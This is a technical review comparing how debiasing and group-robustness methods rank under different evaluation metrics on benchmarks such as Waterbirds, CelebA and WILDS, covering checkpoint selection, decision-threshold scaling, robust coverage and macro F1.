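SelecMix has the highest conflicting accuracy and the lowest mean in all three settings. Its aligned accuracy is far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that it learned something close to the reversed rule. With 5% conflicting examples, the gap between its two accuracies is 68 points, compared with 36 for ERM. Judging by that gap, SelecMix depended on fur colour more than ERM did, but in the opposite direction. It would score higher than ERM on a mixed test set only if more than 71% of the animals were conflicting.

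Waterbirds shows the same pattern. With 1% conflicting examples, SelecMix scored 85.8% on conflicting birds and ERM scored 44.6%, but on aligned birds SelecMix scored only 33.7% and ERM scored 92.4%. The mean of the two was therefore lower for SelecMix, at 59.8% against 68.5%. With 5% conflicting examples, the means were 54.1% for SelecMix and 76.0% for ERM.

*BiasEdit* states in its appendix that SelecMix has the highest conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ too, but the accompanying tables put BiasEdit first, by 75.4% to 73.6% with 1% conflicting examples. SelecMix still had the lowest mean accuracy in that setting, 69.3%. On Colored MNIST, BiasEdit leads on both conflicting and mean accuracy at every ratio. DeNetDM's aligned accuracy on that dataset is listed as 100.00% under one checkpoint rule and 1.00% under the other. The lower figure is probably a misprint, and it pulls the listed mean down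 to 23.8%.

Using the mean favors Seo and colleagues' own method, BiasEdit, which ranks first on it throughout but only third on conflicting accuracy in the table above. They also ran the rival methods themselves, though there is no sign that they handicapped LfF+BE. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022), which introduced that method, reported 81.5% and 88.6% on Dogs & Cats with 1% and 5% conflicting examples, and the rerun gave 83.3% and 88.2%. The original paper presented the 81.5% as a gain of 33 points over ERM, but in the rerun LfF+BE's mean is 9 points below ERM's.

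BiasEdit's lead is harder to interpret because it uses large pretrained models that the other methods don't. When no training examples break the spurious pattern, the training data can't determine whether "cat" means the animal or the dark fur, and BiasEdit gets that information from the pretrained models. The reversal between SelecMix and ERM doesn't depend on this advantage.

### Picking the checkpoint on test data

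Seo and colleagues also report every result using the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on in-distribution validation data, a random fifth of the training set. Here are the Waterbirds results with no conflicting training examples.

| Method | Conflicting, chosen on validation data | Conflicting, chosen on test data | Mean, chosen on validation data | Mean, chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
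| SelecMix | 54.7 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| LfF+BE | 63.1 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| DFA | 38.0 | 72.4 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| LfF | 39.9 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 67.6 |
| BiasEdit | 58.3 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| BiasAdv | 23.6 | 39.1 | 58.8 | 64.6 |
| ERM | 21.7 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| DeNetDM | 21.7 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 63.3 |
| SoftCon | 25.7 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 63.5 |

Choosing on test data raises SelecMix's accuracy on conflicting examples by 29 points, which moves it from third place to first, but its mean drops from second place to last. BiasEdit falls from second to fifth on conflicting accuracy. The largest shift is on Dogs & Cats with 5% conflicting examples, where SelecMix gains 49 points and moves from seventh place to first. ERM gains only 3 points there and falls from fourth to seventh.

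SelecMix's over-correction on Waterbirds therefore comes partly from the choice of checkpoint, and stopping at a different point would have given a reasonably balanced model. On Dogs & Cats, the problem seems to lie more in the method itself, because its mean is the lowest of the nine under both rules.

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score uses the test labels to choose which model the paper reports. The published figure is then the maximum of many scores on the same images, and a developer without those labels could not make the same choice. Some of that maximum is due to luck, but luck explains little of a 49-point rise. When the test contains only conflicting examples, this rule also favours the checkpoint whose predictions go most strongly against the shortcut. Lee, Park and colleagues state that they report the best test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

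In-distribution validation avoids the leak but favors aligned accuracy. If the training set has no conflicting examples, a random fifth of it held out for validation has none either, so validation accuracy is just aligned accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues propose choosing by the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy on validation data, which is low whenever either part is low. Someone must mark which validation images are conflicting, and the score cannot work if there are none. With 0.5% conflicting training examples, choosing by this score instead of average validation accuracy raised accuracy on the mixed Waterbirds test from 60.8% to 66.4%, averaged over their nine methods. On BFFHQ at the same ratio, it made almost no difference.

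### The case for leaving aligned examples out

On an aligned image, the shortcut and the real feature both lead to the correct answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model uses the real feature. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) removes the aligned half of the BFFHQ test set because a biased classifier gets those faces right anyway, which inflates its score. A model that follows the shortcut fails on the remaining, conflicting images, so the score isolates reliance on the shortcut. The argument is sound if the only question is whether a model still follows the shortcut.

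Accuracy on conflicting images alone is a weaker basis for ranking methods, because a model can also classify these images correctly by reversing the shortcut. This is a serious problem with two classes, where ruling out one answer leaves only the other. On Colored MNIST with ten digits, knowing that a red digit is probably not a zero still leaves nine possibilities, so high conflicting accuracy is much harder to achieve by over-correction. Reporting accuracy on aligned images as well shows whether a model has reversed the shortcut, and it takes little extra work because the model is already trained and the images already exist.

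Researchers noticed the trade-off well before the BiasEdit comparison. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) reports a failure to reproduce the published LfF results on CelebA. With its default setting, the method reached 86% on the rarest group, blond men, but had low accuracy on the other groups. After the researchers retuned it for group-balanced accuracy, it scored 77.8% on that metric, below the 80.3% of ordinary training.

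To study the choice of tuning data, they averaged the group accuracies with weights $p_g^{\alpha}$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the training set. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the training weights, $\alpha=0$ gives equal weights, and negative values favour rare groups. As they varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 2 on the CelebA validation data, the selected models' accuracy on blond men varied widely for group DRO and group reweighting. They asked authors to disclose any use of the test distribution in model selection and to compare the results with those from other tuning distributions.

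### Target sets with a single group

Some recent work on domain adaptation narrows the test further. In this setting, a method trains on labelled source data and unlabelled images from the target population, where it will be used. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use one minority group as the whole target and the other three groups as the source. The target is waterbirds on land for Waterbirds and blond men for CelebA. The CelebA target has 1,387 unlabelled training images. The paper reports 642 test images for both datasets, which may be an error.

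On these targets, the method scored 87.3% and 85.0%, compared with 48.4% and 35.5% for ERM trained on the source groups. Giving the source groups no weight fits domain adaptation's aim of doing well on the target. But every image in such a target set has the same label, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on the first one. The method doesn't learn directly from target labels, but its settings were tuned on a few labelled target images, which can favour settings that lean towards the single correct answer. Without target labels for tuning, the scores fell to 83.3% and 76.0%, still far above ERM. The results table doesn't include source-group accuracies, which would show how much of the gain came from a general shift towards "waterbird" and "blond".

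## CelebA: three accuracy measures and three orderings

CelebA's official test set covers all four combinations of hair colour and gender, so researchers can compare methods on more than blond men. The dataset has 202,599 photographs, 162,770 of them for training. Gender misleads classifiers trained to recognize blond hair because almost all the blond people in the training images are women. Sagawa and colleagues counted 1,387 blond men among the training images, or 0.85%. Blond people of both genders make up 14.9% of the training set, according to group counts in Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

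CelebA's test set keeps roughly the training set's group proportions, so pooled and training-weighted accuracy are nearly the same. At the training proportions, a classifier that always answered "not blond" would have a pooled accuracy of about 85%, a group-balanced accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking. The dataset's gender attribute is binary and comes from an outside annotator, and the paper argues that linking it to hair colour reinforces views about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. This objection is ethical, since CelebA passes the paper's statistical tests. ERM's accuracy differs widely between CelebA's groups, and worst-group scores clearly separate the methods.

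*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which proposes a way to correct a trained model without bias labels, still uses CelebA. Its CelebA table compares the method with JTT, group DRO and DFR by worst-group accuracy alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each method loses on the other groups.

### Three rankings of six methods

Seo and Han trained a small image network, ResNet-18, with each of several methods and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows six of the methods, with the rank on each measure in brackets.

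| Method | Pooled | Group-balanced | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.5 (1) | 77.7 (6) | 34.5 (6) |
| Class subsampling | 94.5 (2) | 87.5 (3) | 65.7 (4) |
| Class reweighting | 94.2 (3) | 88.7 (2) | 70.6 (3) |
| Group DRO | 93.2 (4) | 92.0 (1) | 88.4 (1) |
| LfF | 92.4 (5) | 81.5 (5) | 55.6 (5) |
| JTT | 89.8 (6) | 85.9 (4) | 75.1 (2) |

ERM ranks first on pooled accuracy but last on group-balanced accuracy, which weights all groups equally. JTT ranks last on pooled accuracy, fourth on group-balanced accuracy and second on worst-group accuracy. The group-balanced and worst-group rankings differ only in that JTT passes the two class-balancing methods. LfF ranks fifth on all three measures.

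The published averages are enough to explain why JTT's rank changes. Multiplying group-balanced accuracy by four gives the sum of the group accuracies, and subtracting the worst one leaves the sum of the other three. The mean of those three is 89.5% for JTT and 94.7% for class reweighting. JTT's worst-group accuracy is 4.5 points higher than class reweighting's, but its mean accuracy on the other groups is about 5 points lower. Worst-group accuracy excludes those other groups, group-balanced accuracy gives them three quarters of the weight, and pooled accuracy gives them nearly all of it. JTT's pooled accuracy is only a few points higher than that of a classifier that never predicts "blond".

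Group DRO gains at least 54 points over ERM on blond men, but the group is so small that this adds only about half a point to pooled accuracy, and losses in the other groups outweigh it. If the other three groups keep their relative sizes, group DRO overtakes ERM on pooled accuracy once blond men make up 4% to 5% of the test set, and JTT does so at roughly 9% to 13%. These estimates come from the published averages and assume that the test set has the training proportions.

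JTT's second place on worst-group accuracy is less certain than its last place on pooled accuracy. JTT leads class reweighting by 4.5 points, but class reweighting's score has a standard deviation of 6.0 points across runs. ERM's score varies about as much, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

The baseline also depends heavily on how long researchers train it and how strongly they penalize large weights. Sagawa and colleagues, using a larger network, report four ERM results on CelebA, with pooled accuracy between 94.6% and 95.8% but worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 47.8%. With standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group (41.1% for both), much as on MultiNLI.

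### Moving the decision threshold

A classifier can make very different errors without any change to what it has learned about the images. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Seo and Han change only this last step, in a procedure they call robust scaling:

1. Train a model in the usual way and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose a multiplying factor for each class and apply it to that class's score on every validation image.
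3. Predict the class with the largest product, and compute the accuracy of each group from the validation labels.
4. Repeat with many factors and keep the ones that maximize the chosen measure, such as worst-group accuracy.
5. Apply those factors to the test images.

With two classes, one factor can stay at 1. Let $p$ be the score for "blond", let $1-p$ be the score for "not blond", and let $s$ be the factor on the blond score. The classifier answers "blond" when $sp > 1-p$, which means

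$$p > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

The usual threshold of 0.5 corresponds to $s=1$. Setting $s=4$ lowers it to 0.2, so a picture with a blond score of 0.3 changes from "not blond" to "blond". Seo and Han search $s=1.05^n$ for integers $n$ from −200 to 200, which covers practically every possible threshold.

Choosing the factor this way raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 82.8%. Choosing it for group-balanced accuracy instead raised that measure from 77.7% to 91.2%. The search takes seconds and involves no retraining. ERM had apparently learned to recognize blond hair on men reasonably well, but its threshold for answering "blond" was too high.

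Lowering the threshold can raise accuracy only on the two blond groups and can lower it only on the two non-blond groups. Most of the images are non-blond, so pooled accuracy eventually falls. A supplementary table in the same paper gives both scores with the factors chosen for worst-group accuracy. It lists 82.1% for scaled ERM, slightly different from the figure in the main results.

| Method | Worst-group, before | Worst-group, after | Pooled, before | Pooled, after |
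|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 82.1 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| Class subsampling | 65.7 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Class reweighting | 70.6 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| Group subsampling | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Group reweighting | 88.6 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Before scaling, the worst-group accuracies of ERM and the two class-balancing methods spanned 36 points. After scaling, they were within 2 points of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. This is strong evidence that class balancing mostly moved the threshold.

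There is also a simple theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose ERM has learned the true probability $p$ that a picture shows blond hair, and that blond people have share $\pi$ of the training set. Class reweighting multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, and the product exceeds 1 exactly when $p > \pi$. An ideal reweighted model is therefore the ERM model with its threshold lowered from 50% to $\pi$, which is 14.9% in CelebA. Real networks don't learn exact probabilities, but Seo and Han still observe that class reweighting gives one point on the curve they plot by varying ERM's threshold.

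Scaling also changes the comparison with JTT. Without scaling, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 40 points higher than ERM's. ERM with the threshold chosen for its worst group beats the unscaled JTT model on all three measures, with 92.2% pooled, 91.1% group-balanced and 82.1% worst-group accuracy.

### How far the threshold explanation goes

Menon, Rawat and Kumar adjusted thresholds after training earlier than Seo and Han, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021). They took models with poor worst-group accuracy and either refitted the last layer or chose a separate threshold for each attribute value on validation data. Both corrections were competitive with changing the training procedure.

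Both corrections effectively change the last layer. In a standard network, multiplying a class probability by $s$ has the same effect on the prediction as adding $\log s$ to that class's constant term, so class-specific scaling adjusts only the constants, while DFR refits the whole layer. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining succeeds mainly because the held-out data has better group balance than the training data, and that it does not improve on ERM when the balance is the same.

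However, average accuracy in their results stayed almost constant as they varied the group balance of the held-out data, even where worst-group accuracy changed a lot. This doesn't fit the idea that every gain in robustness lowers average accuracy. Seo and Han's own claim became milder over time. The abstract of the workshop version, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, says that the gains "mainly" come from trade-offs with average accuracy, and the published abstract says "often".

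Scaling improved both measures in one case, when Seo and Han chose the factor to maximize ERM's pooled accuracy. Pooled accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 45.0%. Part of ERM's apparent weakness on CelebA therefore comes from the ordinary threshold, which was a poor choice for that model and can be changed without lowering pooled accuracy.

The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. In the ERM results on Waterbirds from Liu and colleagues, the two low-scoring groups belonged to different classes. A lower threshold for "waterbird" would help waterbirds on land and hurt landbirds on water. Scaling accordingly raised ERM's worst-group accuracy there by only 5.3 points, from 76.3% to 81.6%, and class reweighting had no benefit at all. On CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy belongs to the rarer class, so a single threshold can correct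 much of the problem. (On two datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with naturally occurring shifts, the gains were 11.0 points and 1.2 points.)

Moving the decision threshold can also lower worst-group accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares methods on groups defined by combinations of demographic attributes, each containing both classes. One method adjusts thresholds after training to maximize balanced accuracy, the mean of accuracy on positive and negative cases, under a fairness constraint. It lost 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy, but only 3.2 points when the paper measured each group by balanced accuracy. A classifier can raise its plain accuracy by favoring the more common class, so most of the apparent loss came from where the threshold was set.

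Threshold choice explains the results of the methods trained with group labels less well. Scaling adds less than 2 points to the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, group reweighting and group subsampling, which suggests that their thresholds were already close to the best for that measure. Even with the best single threshold, ERM trails group DRO by 7.6 points on worst-group accuracy and 1.5 points on pooled accuracy, though both differences are small compared with the original 54-point gap.

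### Different thresholds for different images

The remaining gap is smaller if the threshold can vary from image to image. In the instance-wise version of their method, Seo and Han sort the validation images into 20 clusters by their network features and find the best factors for each cluster. Each test image gets the factors of the nearest cluster. This requires no attribute labels at test time, but the clusters can partly separate men from women if the network represents the difference.

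This method raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 88.7%, about the same as unscaled group DRO, and raised group DRO's to 90.0%. On Waterbirds, where a single threshold had helped little, ERM went from 76.3% to 89.3%. This fits the explanation above, since the threshold can move in opposite directions for different clusters.

Seo and Han also tried choosing scaling factors separately for men and women, using a second classifier to estimate gender in the test images. ERM then reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy, against 88.4% for group DRO without scaling. ERM still reached 88.4% when only a thousandth of the training images, about 160 pictures, had gender labels. The result shows how much information about blond men an ordinary network contains, but the system now has to guess each person's gender and treat men and women differently, which would make it even less acceptable to anyone persuaded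 by Bell and colleagues' objection.

Seo and Han concede in their limitations section that scaling does not teach a network debiased features. They add that existing training methods may not either, and may mostly be adjusting predictions. Their CelebA results support this well for class balancing. The evidence for group DRO is mixed, because ERM matches it only when ERM uses thresholds that vary between images and the group DRO model has not had the same adjustment.

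### Robust coverage

Two published models may be at very different positions on similar trade-off curves. Seo and Han therefore compare whole curves by robust coverage, the area under the best attainable curve, which they define as

$$\int_0^1 \max_s \{R_s : A_s \ge c\}\,dc ,$$

where $A_s$ is average accuracy with factors $s$, and $R_s$ is worst-group accuracy. For each required average accuracy $c$, the formula takes the highest worst-group accuracy among the factors that meet the requirement. Seo and Han approximate the integral with 1,000 slices. Replacing $R_s$ with group-balanced accuracy gives a second version.

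The ranking by worst-group coverage is different from all three in the accuracy table.

| Method | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | 87.3 |
| ERM | 83.0 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 |
| Class subsampling | 81.5 |
| JTT | 77.3 |
| LfF | 74.1 |

When methods are ranked by coverage instead of worst-group accuracy, ERM rises from last to second, practically level with class reweighting, and JTT drops from second to fifth. JTT's unscaled model was better than ERM's on the worst group, but ERM achieves better combinations of the two accuracies when both models' thresholds can be adjusted. Group DRO remains first, though its lead over ERM nearly disappears with the group-balanced version of coverage (88.3 versus 88.1).

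Coverage barely reflects how quickly worst-group accuracy falls as the required average accuracy rises. Scaled ERM reaches its best worst-group accuracy at an average accuracy of about 92%, so for every requirement below that level, the formula uses the same factor and adds the same height to the area. Worst-group accuracy trades off against average accuracy only between 92% and 96%, which is less than a twentieth of the range. Coverage is therefore mostly the best worst-group accuracy that any threshold can reach, multiplied by a number slightly below one.

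The published coverage figures also seem to be based on better thresholds than a developer could choose. In Seo and Han's results, no factor raises ERM's average accuracy above about 95.8%, and the range above that adds nothing to the coverage integral. A coverage of 83.0 therefore requires a peak worst-group accuracy of at least 86.6%, but the factor chosen on validation data gave only 82.8% on the test set.

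In a supplementary comparison, which starts from lower coverage values, taking the factors from validation data instead of test data reduced coverage from 78.9 to 75.9 for ERM, from 84.2 to 81.0 for group DRO and from 77.2 to 71.8 for class reweighting. The order of the three did not change, but class reweighting lost the most, so the near tie in the table above may depend on choosing the factors with test data.

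Group subsampling and ERM have almost the same coverage, 83.6 and 83.0. But with thresholds chosen on validation data, group subsampling's worst-group accuracy on the test set is 88.3%, about 6 points higher than ERM's 82.1%. A developer who cares about the worst group would miss this difference by comparing only coverage.

### Group labels and the choice of one threshold

Robust scaling needs validation images labelled by group, so scaled ERM depends on group information. But its competitors usually need the same labels for model selection, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges for every method it compares. Scaling also needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, which requires one for each of the 162,770 training images.

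Seo and Han tested how many labelled images it needs by repeating the experiment with parts of the validation set. The table gives ERM's worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Share of validation set | One set of factors | Instance-wise factors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8 (3.3) | 88.7 (0.9) |
| 50% | 83.3 (3.7) | 86.9 (2.0) |
| 10% | 82.4 (4.3) | 84.4 (6.3) |
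| 1% | 79.2 (10.3) | 60.4 (14.4) |

With 1% of the validation set, a single set of factors averages 79.2%, but the standard deviation is 10.3 points, so any one attempt could turn out much worse. That sample has roughly 200 images, and at the usual share only about two would show blond men. Instance-wise scaling has to divide the same images among 20 clusters, and it loses most of its advantage even with considerably larger samples. A developer with so few labels might do better to balance the classes, which requires no group labels and gave 70.6%.

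A developer also has to pick one threshold before using the classifier. The area under the curve averages over requirements the developer doesn't have, including average accuracies far too low to be acceptable. The height of the curve at the required average is more useful. If the classifier must have an average accuracy of at least 93%, group DRO is the best choice among the scaled models above, with an average of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.7%. If the requirement is 95%, group DRO is ruled out despite having the highest coverage of the six methods, because its average reached only 93.9% with a single set of factors and 94.7% with instance-wise ones. ERM can meet the 95% requirement, but at its highest average, 95.8%, it misclassifies more than half of the images in its worst group.

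## WILDS: a different official metric for each dataset

Researchers using Waterbirds and CelebA can choose which accuracies to report. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of ten datasets and narrowed that choice by naming an official metric for each one. The training and test examples differ in ways that arise naturally, for instance because the test photographs come from other cameras or later years. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues chose the metrics with experts in each field to reflect the errors that matter in practice. According to the WILDS website, a later update added unlabelled data to eight datasets but left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged, so newer scores remain comparable with the original ones.

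### Which examples each metric weights

| Dataset | Task | Official metric | Examples with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | Images from the region with the lowest accuracy |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap picture | Macro F1 | Rare species |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups | The identity and label with the lowest accuracy |
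| Amazon | Predict a star rating from a review | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Reviewers whose ratings the model often gets wrong |

FMoW has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so a plain average would mostly reflect the regions with more data. In CivilComments, the concern is that classifiers flag harmless comments for mentioning a particular identity. Some WILDS datasets do use a plain average. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tissue images with and without tumours, and Koh and colleagues considered average accuracy reasonable there.

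For Amazon, the aim is consistent accuracy across users. ERM's accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and a minimum over more than a thousand people would depend on one unusual reviewer. The official metric, the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, is less extreme but still coarse, because each test reviewer has only 75 reviews. ERM leads group DRO on this metric by 53.8% to 53.3%. A reviewer's accuracy is 53.3% with 40 correct reviews and 54.7% with 41, so the published means and standard deviations fit three group DRO runs at 40 and ERM runs at 40, 40 and 41. ERM's lead would then come from one review in one run. Its lead in average accuracy, 71.9% to 70.0%, is much clearer.

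### Macro F1 and rare species

Camera traps take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. For each class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of its images that the classifier labels correctly, $FN_c$ the number it misses, and $FP_c$ the number of other images it wrongly labels as $c$. The F1 score of the class is

$$F_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c},$$

which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of the class's images that the classifier finds). Macro F1 is the plain mean of $F_c$ over the classes present in the test set.

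About a third of the iWildCam pictures are empty, so the "empty" class carries about a third of the weight in average accuracy, but in macro F1 it is only one of 182 equally weighted classes. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor.

Mistakes on common classes can also lower a rare species' score. If a classifier finds all ten test images of a species but also assigns ten empty pictures to it, the species' F1 score falls from 100% to 67%. With 42,791 test images, those ten errors lower accuracy by 0.02 points and macro F1 by about 0.18 points if all 182 classes are present.

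Koh and colleagues tested ERM and three methods that use camera labels. CORAL penalizes differences between cameras in the means and covariances of the network's features. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best final classifier would differ between cameras. Group DRO treats each camera as a group. The scores below are for cameras absent from training, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

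| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 73.3 (4.3) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 72.7 (2.0) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| ERM | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| IRM | 59.8 (3.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |

Group DRO leads ERM by 1.1 points on accuracy and trails by 7.1 on macro F1. The accuracy lead is not reliable, because it is smaller than either method's standard deviation and group DRO has lower accuracy than ERM on the other three evaluation sets, by 2.7 to 4.1 points. The macro F1 difference is reliable, because group DRO trails on all four sets. CORAL's lead over ERM is also doubtful, since ERM has higher macro F1 on the other three sets.

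If two models have similar accuracy but one has a much lower macro F1, that one must do worse on classes with few images. Group DRO's use of cameras as groups may explain its lower macro F1. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that half of the cameras recorded fewer than five classes and none recorded more than 24. Giving a difficult camera more weight therefore favors the few species seen there and reduces the weight on rare species elsewhere. Weighting all classes equally in training didn't help either, with a macro F1 of 26.2 and an accuracy of 68.8%, both below ERM's.

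*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced Fish, a second method that shows the effect of class weights more directly. Fish scored about 1 point higher than ERM on accuracy and weighted F1, but about 1 point lower on macro F1. Weighted F1 averages the same class scores as macro F1 but weights each class by its number of images, so the weights must cause the reversal between the two. The paper suggests that Fish is worse at classifying rarer species.

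Accuracy and macro F1 still lead to different conclusions in newer work. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), the full reweighting method beat a variant of it on iWildCam by 2.5 points of accuracy (interval 0.5 to 4.5), but the difference in macro F1 was −0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports its iWildCam results as accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gains extend to rare species.

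Macro F1 is less reliable when some classes have few test images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that many iWildCam classes have ten or fewer, too few to estimate a model's performance on them well. The standard deviations in the table don't include this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a comparison of wildlife models on British camera-trap pictures, two species with three images each widened the confidence intervals for macro F1. Three models still ranked in the same order on accuracy and macro F1.

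Worst-camera accuracy would probably be even less stable. Cameras in iWildCam have between 1 and 8,494 pictures each, and accuracy on a camera with one picture can only be 0% or 100%.

### One order on FMoW, two on CivilComments

Seo and Han trained ERM, group DRO and group reweighting on FMoW and CivilComments and reported the same three measures as for CelebA. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets.

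| Dataset | Method | Pooled | Group-balanced | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | ERM | 52.6 (0.8) | 51.7 (0.5) | 34.5 (1.4) |
| FMoW | Group DRO | 52.0 (0.4) | 50.4 (0.7) | 33.7 (2.0) |
| FMoW | Group reweighting | 50.1 (1.3) | 49.0 (0.9) | 31.4 (1.1) |
| CivilComments | ERM | 92.3 (0.4) | 75.0 (1.2) | 54.5 (6.8) |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 90.0 (0.1) | 78.4 (0.6) | 67.7 (0.6) |
| CivilComments | Group reweighting | 87.2 (1.0) | 78.4 (0.2) | 64.7 (1.1) |

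On FMoW, the methods rank in the same order in every column. ERM leads group reweighting by 2.5 to 3.1 points, more than the standard deviation of either method. Its lead over group DRO is less certain, at 0.6, 1.3 and 0.8 points. Only the 1.3-point lead, in group-balanced accuracy, is larger than both standard deviations.

The regional scores published by Koh and colleagues support the same order. Their ERM model had higher mean accuracy than CORAL, IRM and group DRO in all five regions, so no weighting of the regions can rank any of these methods above it. However, its margins over group DRO are small, from 0.5 to 1.5 points. Group DRO used years as its groups in this experiment, so its training objective didn't single out the worst region.

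On the test images, which date from 2016 or later, ERM's worst region was Africa, where it classified 32.3% correctly, compared with 55% to 59% elsewhere. On images from before 2013, the same model scored 69.1% in Africa, above its scores in Asia, Europe and the Americas, so a worst-region score on those images would have measured accuracy in a different region. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period.

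On FMoW, the ranking of Fish and ERM appeared to depend on the metric, but this reversal disappeared when researchers tuned the ERM baseline. Fish scored 34.6% in the worst region against 32.3% for the original ERM model, but its average accuracy was lower, at 51.8% against 53.0%. Irie and colleagues trained ERM with smaller batches and a higher learning rate, and evaluated checkpoints more often. Their model matched Fish in the worst region, at 34.8%, and clearly beat it on average, at 55.6%.

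Irie and colleagues also found that the metric used to choose a checkpoint can affect the reported scores. In one FMoW configuration, choosing by worst-region accuracy instead of average accuracy raised worst-region test accuracy from 33.8% to 34.4% and lowered average accuracy from 53.8% to 52.5%. On iWildCam, a 2.5-point difference in validation accuracy between checkpoints chosen by different metrics disappeared on the test set.

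On CivilComments, ERM ranks first on pooled accuracy and last on the other two measures. It leads group DRO by 2.3 points in pooled accuracy and trails it by 3.4 points in group-balanced accuracy, and both gaps are large compared with the standard deviations. Its 13.2-point deficit in worst-group accuracy is also larger than the spread, but the size of that deficit is uncertain because ERM's standard deviation is 6.8 points. Koh and colleagues found the same reversal over five runs, with 92.2% average and 56.0% worst-group accuracy for ERM and 89.9% and 70.0% for group DRO. The order of ERM and group DRO is therefore more certain here than on FMoW.

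The cause resembles the one on CelebA. Toxic comments are a minority, and ERM is less accurate on them. When Koh and colleagues balanced only the two classes, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%, nearly the same result as group DRO. In Seo and Han's experiment, class-specific scaling of ERM also closed much of the gap.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports newer worst-group results for groups based on automatically detected shortcut features. With the language model BERT, DFR scored 70.7% and ERM 59.0%. With RoBERTa, a related model, DFR scored 72.1% and ERM 55.7%. These gaps are several times the reported spreads, which are at most 2.8 points.

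The lowest-scoring group is sometimes a non-toxic one. A model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. If that model labeled more comments toxic, its worst-group score would probably fall further.

### Comments that count in several groups

CivilComments annotations record which of eight identities a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues divide the comments mentioning each identity by whether they are labeled toxic, which gives 16 groups. Without that division, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses these 16 groups for worst-group accuracy.

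These groups overlap. One harmless comment in the dataset, which asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, belongs to both the non-toxic Black and non-toxic LGBTQ groups, so a classifier that flags it as toxic loses accuracy in both. Group-balanced accuracy counts this error twice, each time divided by the size of the group, whereas pooled accuracy counts it once.

At least 46% of the test set's 133,782 comments mention none of the eight identities and so belong to no group. The 16 group sizes add up to only 71,854, even counting a comment once for each group it belongs to. Comments outside the groups affect pooled accuracy but not the group-balanced or worst-group score.

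Unlike on Waterbirds, pooled accuracy on CivilComments is therefore not a weighted average of the group accuracies. Koh and colleagues published all 16 group accuracies for a group DRO model that balanced only the two labels. Their average, weighted by group size, is 83.9%, while the model's accuracy on the whole test set was 90.2%. One method could even be more accurate than another on all 16 groups and still have lower pooled accuracy, if it did worse on comments that mention no identity.

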